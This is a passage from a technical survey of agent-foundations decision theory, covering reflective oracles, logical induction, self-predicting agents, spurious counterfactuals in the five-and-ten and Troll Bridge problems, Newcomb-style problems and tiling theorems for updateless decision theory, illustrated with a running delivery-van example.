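Suppose a program D asks the oracle whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below ½, D would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, which contradicts q being below ½. If q were above ½, D would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, which is also a contradiction. So q must be ½. D then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random. D can't falsify the prediction by reversing the oracle's answers, because the prediction is a probability of ½ and reversing the answers produces that same probability.

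An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. In an example from the same paper, action 0 earns 20 dollars and action 1 earns 15, which one can rescale to utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with a probability above one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. This is a roundabout way to compare 20 with 15, but it also works when the payoffs depend on other agents that are reasoning about this one. Each agent asks the oracle one question instead of simulating the others, because two agents that simulated each other would never finish.

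In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Two players who could predict each other perfectly would have no consistent way to play. If the first were going to show heads, the second would show tails, but the first would foresee this and show tails too. With a shared reflective oracle, both show heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose using a shared reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle.

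In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe how a program can estimate its own output probabilities by repeated halving. The program checks whether a probability is above one half and, if the answer is no, whether it is above one quarter. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide. The program can never confirm an exact value, because a query about exactly that value may return a random answer.

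A program with such an oracle can therefore have an arbitrarily accurate self-model. No real machine can have one, since a reflective oracle isn't computable. The nearest substitute is a limit-computable oracle, which Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed to exist in 2016. An ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that settle on this oracle's answers, but it can never tell how close its latest guess is. A bounded agent could run the program for a while, but it would get a self-model of unknown accuracy, which isn't much use to a gate that has to decide by a deadline. All the agents would also have to use the same oracle, which determines in advance which equilibrium they will play if a game has several.

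### Trusting what one will believe later

*Logical Induction* (2016) constructs a logical inductor, an ordinary program that is far too slow to be practical. Every day it assigns new probabilities to sentences, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. We can treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The defining condition is that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited sum.

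Ordinary probability theory includes a modest kind of trust in one's later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, illustrates this with the probability that a suspect named Scarlet is guilty. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of finding evidence that would raise this probability to 0.8, and that it will otherwise drop to 0.2. Today's probability must then be the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A logical inductor meets a similar condition, but its beliefs also change because it sees more proofs and has longer to think.

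Self-trust goes further. Ask a logical inductor for the probability of φ on the assumption that it will later consider φ more than 95 per cent likely. It will answer at least 0.95, even if it now finds φ improbable. To state this for day n, let w be a weight that depends on the later probability of φ: 0 if that probability is p or less, 1 if it is more than a small amount above p, and rising steadily in between. Then

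Eₙ(φ · w) ≳ p · Eₙ(w)

where Eₙ is the average by the inductor's beliefs on day n, φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to nothing as n grows.

The weight is gradual because of paradoxical sentences like S, such as "on a certain later day, I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the inductor assumes that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would be false, and it is right to disagree with its later self. If it assumes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. This agrees with its later self, so the general rule still holds.

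A simplified trade shows why the guarantee holds, and why it holds only in the long run. Suppose the inductor sells φ for 70 cents on the assumption that its price will later be above 95 cents. A trader can buy at 70, cancel the deal if the price doesn't rise that far, and otherwise sell at 95, gaining 25 cents. If the inductor kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the definition forbids. But even a million such mistakes bring only a finite profit, so the definition allows them and sets no deadline for the last one.

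For the van program, this would mean that if another night of calculation would convince it that Q always finishes, it would eventually be right to expect that conclusion to be sound, though it may not be right yet on the night it installs Q. The theorem also covers only the same program's later beliefs, not those of a successor that forms beliefs by a rewritten method or has different goals. A bounded agent could aim for this kind of self-trust, but it couldn't run the known general construction at a useful speed, and it wouldn't know when the guarantee had taken effect.

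### A learner that is part of what it learns about

Logical inductors learn from proofs, but an agent in the world also learns from observations, which its own behaviour can affect. The standard ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with every environment that a program can generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, adjusts the weights as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

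This kind of learning works if the agent starts by giving the true hypothesis a positive weight w, however small. Its combined forecast then gives any sequence of events at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every event with certainty and has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly the weight expected for a program of 1,000 bits. Multiply together the probabilities the agent gave to the events that happened. Each time it gives the actual event a probability of one half or less, this product falls by at least half. The product can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. For a program of one megabyte, the limit is about eight million times.

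In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this positive weight a "grain of truth." They showed that if each player of a repeated game gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. AIXI's beliefs don't meet it, because no program can carry out AIXI's full calculation, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

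Adding the missing strategies one by one doesn't help. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from the list player 2 considers. If player 2 adds it, player 2's beliefs change, and so does player 2's best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from player 1's list. If player 1 adds it, player 1's best strategy may change too, and so on without end.

Some small lists avoid the problem. One is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting always gives the higher payoff in that round. The list contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or indefinitely, but defect forever once either player has defected. Against an opponent drawn from this list, a best reply is also on the list, so the list contains a grain of truth. But the players have to know the game and rule out nearly every other way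 of playing it.

For a long time the published results were mostly impossibility proofs. In 2016 three researchers got around them by listing all the strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. To choose well against opponents from this list, a player has to compare the values of actions, which the oracle can do as it did for the 20 and 15 dollars. A program with the oracle can therefore play the best reply, so that reply is already on the list. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers, say that the 2016 solution didn't state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. The 2016 work focused on unknown games and on players who sometimes act as though one hypothesis, drawn at random from their beliefs, were true.

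The 2025 version also covers the original problem. In a known repeated game, players who maximise expected reward eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, they may never learn enough because they may think exploring is too dangerous. The proof for unknown games therefore still needs players who act on randomly drawn hypotheses. All these strategies are limit-computable, so a machine can approximate them, but again without any measure of how good the approximation is.

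### Predicting one's own actions

The players described so far learn about each other. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023, also keeps a set of hypotheses about its own strategy and adjusts them as it watches itself act. It picks the action that would be best now if it afterwards behaved as it predicts it will, rather than planning its whole future. Catt and colleagues showed that its behaviour approaches that of AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its predictions about itself become accurate. They left open whether any set of hypotheses could ensure this accuracy. Wyeth and colleagues found one by using reflective oracles.

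*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by dropping the separation between the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including what the agent does and what it observes. A single set of weights on these hypotheses gives the agent both a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts its next observation. Both actions and observations change the weights.

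Suppose that a second van runs similar software, and that the van program considers four universes for tomorrow morning:

| This van | The other van | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| coast road | coast road | 0.4 |
| hill road | hill road | 0.4 |
| coast road | hill road | 0.1 |
| hill road | coast road | 0.1 |

Before it chooses, the program gives the other van an even chance of taking the coast road. Once it has chosen the coast road itself, only the first and third universes remain, and the chance rises to 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 per cent. Self-AIXI would stay at 50 per cent, because it keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. (Whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence when it decides what to do is a disputed question in decision theory.)

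If the agent gives some weight to the actual universe, its predictions of observations and of its own actions both converge on the truth. Unusually, this truth depends on the learner, since an agent with different initial weights might act differently, which would change the universe it had to learn about. An ordinary predictor over computable universes fails here, as AIXI does, because its hypotheses don't include the agent that relies on it. Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions that avoid this problem, one with reflective oracles and one with a new predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use it.

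An agent's self-model affects its choices only if its planning is limited, because an agent with unlimited planning works out the best action for every future situation directly. Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. At first the self-model may predict almost random actions. Once it has learned to predict an agent that plans three steps ahead, planning three steps and then relying on the self-model amounts to planning six. The self-model learns to predict this better behaviour in turn. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, such an agent comes to act as if it planned its whole future. This is perhaps the theory's clearest case of improvement that depends on an accurate self-model, although the agent never edits its code.

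The convergence theorem covers only what actually happens, but an agent considering a change to itself needs to know how it would behave after a change it may never make. Suppose the van program could spend one morning mapping the back lanes. It would deliver five fewer parcels that day and one more on every later day that it used the lanes. If its self-model wrongly predicts that it would keep to the main roads anyway, the program expects no gain from mapping and doesn't do it, so it never discovers that the prediction was wrong.

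Meulemans and colleagues see their agent as an idealised version of current systems built on large models, which also predict actions and observations together. Those systems are bounded, and nothing guarantees that they give any weight to an accurate description of themselves. No real machine can implement the ideal agent, and its guarantee, like that of logical induction, holds only in the long run.

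Meulemans and colleagues also require the self-model to contain a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent must give every action it could take some positive probability, including those it has every reason to avoid. The agent judges an action by predicting what it would observe given that it takes that action. If it were certain that it wouldn't take the action, calculating this prediction would mean dividing by a probability of zero, so the result would be undefined.

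## Choosing an action when the agent can derive its own choice

A program that has its own code can sometimes work out what it will do before it acts. It then lacks the grain of uncertainty that Meulemans and colleagues require, and conditioning on an action it is certain it won't take would mean dividing by zero. An agent that reasons with proofs never divides by a probability, so it avoids this failure. But it can prove a true statement about an action it won't take, and make a worse choice because of it.

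### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent A and the world U are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's text by the same trick as a quine. U outputs 5 if A outputs 5, and 10 if A outputs 10. Before it chooses, A spends a long time looking for a proof, in a theory T that contains arithmetic, of a sentence of this form:

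(if A = 5, then U = x) and (if A = 10, then U = y)

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The design looks safe, because A takes the smaller bill only if it has a proof that taking it pays more.

Yet if A searches for long enough, it takes the five. Let M be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". The following argument works inside T:

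1. Suppose T proves M.
2. A's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so A takes the five.
3. U outputs 5, so the first half of M is true.
4. A doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
5. So if T proves M, then M is true.

Löb's theorem turns a proof of line 5 into a proof of M. A finds such a proof and takes the five, which makes M true.

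All the axioms here are true, and A has an exact copy of its own code. M is also true, but it gives no useful information about what the ten-dollar bill is worth. The Alignment Forum's entry *spurious counterfactuals* uses that term for low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes A more likely to find the proof.

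Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example favors the five, because A takes the five whenever it finds a suitable proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what the two bills yield, shortest first, and take the better bill. It would take the ten here, since the direct proofs of the payoffs are very short. But if U did the same thing in a roundabout way, the direct proofs would get longer while the spurious one stayed about as short, and the agent might find the spurious one first. Limiting the search to a finite length doesn't help much either. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed.

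The same thing could happen at a gate. If the van program chose between P and Q the way A chooses between the bills, it might prove that installing Q would deliver no parcels, which would be true only because the program was going to keep P.

### Acting against one's own predictions

One repair is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether T proves that the agent won't take some action, and if so, takes that action at once. In the five-and-ten problem, T can easily prove that taking the ten yields 10. A proof that taking the ten yields 0 would therefore give a proof that A doesn't take the ten, and the rule would make A take it. This argument can be formalized in T, so T would also prove that A takes the ten, which is a contradiction. So if T is consistent, it can't prove that taking the ten yields 0, nor can it prove in advance which action A will take.

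An agent could also assign probabilities to its own actions, since it may know its code perfectly and still be unsure of its hardware. Demski and Garrabrant object that a little uncertainty lets the agent calculate the value of each action, but the result may not be sensible. Suppose the van program nearly always takes the coast road and delivers 40 parcels, though it could deliver 44 by the hill road. It gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking the hill road, only because a cosmic ray might damage its memory. A damaged program would deliver perhaps five parcels, so the program estimates five for the hill road and stays on the coast road.

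Logical inductors have a similar problem. A trader can bet that an action the agent never takes would turn out badly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that this trader loses no money and can make the same bet again the next day, because the agent never takes the action that would test it.

Exploration provides the missing test. If the van program chose a road at random on one morning in a hundred, it would soon learn about the 44 parcels. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those mornings as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones.

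But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a habit. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, so an agent that explores at random learns that stealing is profitable. If it then made stealing its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

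### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, gives a harder test. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for wading through a stream instead. A troll blows up the bridge, and the agent loses 10 points, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason such as faulty logic.

This agent uses probabilities and its own version of the chicken rule. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses, and if it gives not crossing a probability of 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise, it picks the option with the higher expected utility, or doesn't cross if they are equal. It is certain of anything T proves. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, that never happens and the bridge is safe.

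Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Inside T, one can argue:

1. Suppose that T proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of C, so if it compared expected utilities, it found −10 for the bridge and 0 for the stream, and would have chosen the stream.
3. It crossed, so it must have given crossing a probability of 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
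5. So if T proves C, then C is true.

By Löb's theorem, T proves C. The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode, and it wades through the stream.

An agent that weighed the risk would do better. If p is the probability that its logic is faulty, the expected value of crossing is 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, which is positive for any p below one half. In the register game, a similar calculation was enough to let the parent build its successor. Here the agent never uses one, because the proof fixes the value of crossing at −10 whatever p is. The agent would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

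Exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also counts a random crossing as a bad reason. Line 3 then has two possible explanations for the crossing, but the bridge explodes in both cases, so the rest of the argument stays the same. The post also claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then find the argument and stop crossing.

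An agent that learns by trial and error, without logical reasoning, can avoid this problem. Its random crossings will go badly, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses on purpose every time and does well. So in this case, being able to reason about its own code makes an agent worse off.

One reader objected that refusing to cross is sane. If an agent crosses only when it has a proof that crossing is safe, then an agent that does cross must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. That is a fair defence of an agent that acts only on proofs, and the post criticises such an agent only for being certain of the explosion, not for staying off the bridge. The reply in the discussion compares the choice to a chess move. A player judges a move by working out what follows from it. A player who instead assumed that only madness could explain the move would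 expect to play the rest of the game terribly, and might avoid a good move only because it looked mad.

Demski uses the example to test theories of choice and doesn't consider such trolls a major danger to real machines. The chicken rule leaves an agent open to the argument about the bridge, but dropping the rule would expose it to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common.

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

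Philosophers had already been arguing for decades about whether someone making a decision can also predict it. Wolfgang Spohn held in 1977 that the probabilities of one's own options are not useful for choosing between them. Isaac Levi reached the same conclusion from an argument about bets, which he restates and defends in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

Suppose the van program prefers the coast road to the hill road, and someone offers it a ticket that pays ten dollars if it takes the coast road. The program can buy the ticket and then take that road, so the ticket is worth buying at any price up to ten dollars. If its betting prices reveal its probabilities, it gives the coast road a probability of 1. Levi holds that an agent can choose only among actions it regards as serious possibilities, so the hill road is no longer an option. The same argument removes the worse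 action from every choice between a better and a worse one, so rules of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi concludes that an agent shouldn't use such probabilities to work out what its options are worth, though he doesn't claim that an agent that has them contradicts itself.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that the ticket's price shows only what the agent would pay for the ticket and the action together. An agent that doubted whether it would take the coast road after paying might well refuse to buy the ticket. Levi answered that an agent with this doubt doesn't control the action, so it is predicting what will happen rather than deliberating.

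In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek defends assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating. He argues that people who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty. Banning these probabilities would also rule out probabilities for other events that depend on the choice. If Hájek's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, then he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is deciding whether to go. He also usually has more evidence about his own choice than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could forecast it and he couldn't.

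Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. A satnav has no route to offer while it recalculates. A detective thinking over new evidence has no current opinion, though she may remember her old one, and she lacks one because she knows more than the constable does. Liu and Price think the dispute is partly about which mental states deserve the name "credence", and that seems right.

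If Spohn and Levi are right, an agent should leave its present choice out of its self-model while it deliberates. It could still predict what it will do at other times, so the van program could estimate how Q will behave next month. But declining to assign a probability to the present choice isn't enough, because the agent in the five-and-ten problem reasoned from its code to an "if" statement without first predicting its choice. An agent would also have to avoid any reasoning from its code that settles the present choice. An ideal reasoner can't do this, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because it already knows everything that follows from its code, including its action.

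If Hájek is right, the agent may use its whole self-model. But as a deterministic program's self-model becomes more accurate, the probabilities it assigns to its options get closer to 0 and 1, and the value of an option with probability 0 is undefined. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a weaker claim, that even full information about a free agent will not always make its action predictable. If so, the difficulty would arise in only some choices. Either way, the agent still needs a method for valuing an action it won't take.

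### What a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to supply

An ordinary counterfactual supposes that some fact about the world is different, for example that the sun has gone out, while a logical counterfactual supposes something logically impossible. Program A's output of 5 is as logically certain as 2 + 2 = 4, but the agent needs to know what it would get if A output 10.

People outside the problem find this easy because they can describe the world as a program with a hole where the agent goes, then put a different agent into the hole. Demski and Garrabrant remark that making the hole is most of the work. Schmidhuber's target theorem already includes such a hole, since it compares the same memory with the switchbit set to 1 and to 0. An agent inside the world can't observe which parts depend on its choice, so it has to work out for itself where the hole goes.

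A theory would first have to give each untaken action a sensible value, even when the agent can prove that it won't take that action, and without assuming that the agent has gone mad or been hit by a cosmic ray. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could help identify genuine consequences. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where one action pays 5 and the other pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent's choice surely has no influence on arithmetic, but proofs can connect the two, as they do in the Troll Bridge problem.

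The theory would also have to determine how much else changes with the action. If two vans run the same code and one supposes that it takes the hill road, it should presumably suppose that the other takes it too. For programs that are merely similar, Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has less control over programs that are less like it, but they don't know how this would work. *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* asks whether supposing that one agent betrays its partner means supposing that every agent with the same decision rule does, or even that early humans betrayed each other and died out.

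Some critics want to avoid logical counterfactuals. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* suggests that an agent can rely on ordinary "if" statements as long as it accepts them while still uncertain what it will do. This fits Levi's account of deliberation, but it works only if the agent can remain uncertain about its choice until it has made it.

Two recent papers in decision theory bear on parts of the problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes structural equations, which give each quantity as a function of its causes, as a common foundation for the field. One can replace the agent's decision rule in the equations and recalculate its action and utility. This makes the view from outside precise, but someone still has to write the equations. *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco, 2025) casts doubt on whether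 counterfactuals about one's own acts add anything to conditional probabilities. On assumptions that both causal decision theorists and their critics accept, the probability that an outcome would follow if one acted equals the probability of that outcome given that one acts. If so, an agent can't fix a misleading conditional probability just by using a counterfactual instead.

Meulemans and colleagues (2025) accept conditional probabilities and explain how much else should change. Like AIXI, their agent favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar programs has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, because similar programs can be compressed together. The agent therefore expects similar programs to act alike, and expects this more strongly the more their descriptions share. This gives an exact definition to the vague idea that control weakens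 as similarity decreases, though no real machine can calculate it. The agent's estimates for actions it never takes can still be wrong.

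## Which decision rules an agent would keep when free to rewrite them

The rule an agent uses to value its options is part of its code, so a self-modifying agent can replace it. The two main rules in decision theory both rank options by expected utility. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what an option would cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it considers what would probably be true if it took the option, including things the option doesn't cause. The agent described by Meulemans and colleagues uses EDT.

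### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb, where the two rules lead to different choices. An open box contains 1,000 dollars, and a closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

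| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent expects 990,000 dollars if it takes one box and 11,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. It would do the same at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. A causal agent reasons that the money is already in place. If q is the probability that the closed box is full, one box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and both are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

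### What a causal agent rewrites itself into

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will read its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday, changing its code can still affect the prediction. If it keeps CDT, it will take both boxes and can expect 11,000 dollars. If it rewrites itself to take one box, it can expect 990,000 dollars. The rewrite causes the gain, so CDT recommends it.

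A different predictor read the agent's code on Sunday and has already filled a second pair of boxes. The agent can't change their contents on Monday, and a successor that left the open box behind would get 1,000 dollars less. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box from Tuesday's predictor and both from Sunday's. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that a causal agent will drop CDT for future problems of this kind but keep it for those already under way.

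The same happens with copies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Neither program's choice causes the other's, so a causal agent assigns the same probability p to the other cooperating, whichever choice it makes itself. It expects 2p points from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 point.

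If the agent can choose its code before anyone copies it, it will choose to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the choice. If it can edit its code only after the copying, it will choose to defect. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday will therefore produce a successor that cooperates with copies of the new code and defects against a copy of the old code made on Sunday.

This successor differs from an updateless agent, which chooses the response that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. An updateless agent that considered both predictors equally accurate would take one box from each. The causal agent's successor treats the two predictors differently because of when the agent rewrote itself, and it has no reason to remove the exception later, because that would still cost it 1,000 dollars.

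An evidential agent takes one box from both predictors, but another problem from Soares and Fallenstein gives it reason to rewrite itself. The agent trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the agent for 100 million dollars only if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay, or there is no scandal and the agent will pay. The researcher explains all this in the request.

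On reading the request, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent known to pay gets the request whenever there is no scandal, and loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent known to refuse gets the request only when there is a scandal, and loses an average of $0.6 million. An evidential agent that foresaw this situation would therefore rewrite itself to refuse.

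### Counterfactual mugging

One problem gives both kinds of agent a reason to rewrite themselves. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, a being called Omega can predict the agent perfectly and tosses a fair coin. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it 100 dollars if so. The agent knows the arrangement. The policy of paying is worth

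½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45

dollars in advance, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Both kinds of agent refuse to pay once they have seen heads. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed tails, and it is no evidence of tails to an agent that has seen heads. The choice is now between losing 10 dollars and losing nothing. Yet the night before, either agent would have judged it worth 45 dollars to become an agent that pays, and would have rewritten itself that way if it could.

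Threats raise the same difficulty. An agent might deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, but after an attack, retaliation only adds to its losses. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent following either CDT or EDT wouldn't retaliate at that point, so its threat isn't credible to anyone who knows which rule it follows.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Most agents respond to an observation by updating, which means replacing their prior, the probabilities they started with, by probabilities that take the observation into account. A UDT agent notes what it has observed but still evaluates its options by the prior. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to an observation o by the formula

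π*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π*(o) = a)

Here π* is the agent's policy, p is its prior, u is utility, and "argmax" picks the available action a with the highest value. For the observation "heads, and Omega wants 10 dollars", the prior still gives tails a probability of one half, so paying has a value of 45 dollars and the agent pays.

UDT 1.0 chooses one row of its policy table at a time, which can go wrong when its choices need to be coordinated. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

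If the agent thinks its other self will press red with probability r, then red is worth 5r dollars and green is worth 10(1 − r). Red looks better whenever r is above two-thirds. An agent that starts out expecting to press red will therefore press it in both rounds and get 5 dollars. Its self-model was accurate, but only because the agent relied on it when choosing.

In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

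π* = argmax_π Eₚ(u | π* = π)

UDT 1.1 compares complete tables, finds that "green, green" has the highest value, and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 would also press green twice if the two rounds looked identical, because one row of the table would cover both. Comparing complete tables requires a much larger search. With two actions and 20 possible observations, UDT 1.0 evaluates 40 actions, while UDT 1.1 compares more than a million tables.

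### When an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself

An agent using UDT should have no need to commit itself in advance, since it already does what it would have committed to. For years this was expected but not proved. In the 2024 post *in defense of open minded udt*, Demski knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so he considered it unknown whether an agent using UDT would choose to keep it. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport gives three such theorems.

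The theorems use the idea of an effective policy, which behaves outwardly like a given policy but contains no self-modification. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with a harmless imitation, such as a robot only pretending to use a soldering iron on its circuits. One then writes the changes it would have made directly into the table. Here is an agent that expects counterfactual mugging the next day:

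| Situation | Original policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| The night before | Change the "heads" row to "pay" | Pretend to change it |
| Heads, and Omega asks for $10 | Refuse | Pay |

If the new rows contain further self-modifications, one repeats the step until none remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single definite result.

They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, since it could walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise every agent that left its code alone could lose utility just for doing so.

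The first theorem is that, in a fair world, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that contains self-modification. For any such policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility in a fair world. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification.

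The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent between paying and rewriting itself to pay, so it doesn't establish that UDT 1.1 is reflectively stable in the strict sense of preferring to stay as it is. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied for another reason. A single calculation fixes the whole policy, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. A powerful agent couldn't work this way, because it has to do new thinking in new situations. The theorem therefore doesn't provide the kind of trust that the Vingean principle requires.

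The second theorem is about UDT 1.0, because UDT 1.0 does leave later choices open. It needs the extra assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good. The button example violates this assumption, because "green, green" is the best policy but pressing green can look worse than pressing red. With the assumption, the proof is short. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one, so each of the effective policy's actions must look at least as good, and none of them is a self-modification. But the assumption is close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable".

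### Trust that rests on self-knowledge

The third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 by having the agent reason about its own rule. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one row of the table, which is not its own row, and can't put another self-modification there.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: changing a row is worth as much as pretending to change it when the row already has the new content.
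- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent knows only that its second response will be the one from that pair, it must still expect at least the pair's full value from its best first response.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the second response that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action this will produce.

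Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness concern the available changes and what the agent expects from them. The other three require self-knowledge, since the agent must know its rule, be certain how some of its own comparisons will turn out, and know what its future choice will be worth.

Suppose the van program could fix its response to a clear morning as "hill road" tonight, an action it values at 44 parcels. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as doing something harmless tonight with "hill road" already in the table, so it can't be worth more than the best pair of a harmless action tonight and a road tomorrow. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the program expects at least that much if tomorrow's road is the one from the best pair, whichever that is. By Action Coordination, it expects that road to look best by itself tomorrow, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it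 expects to take it. So it expects at least 44 parcels if it leaves the table alone.

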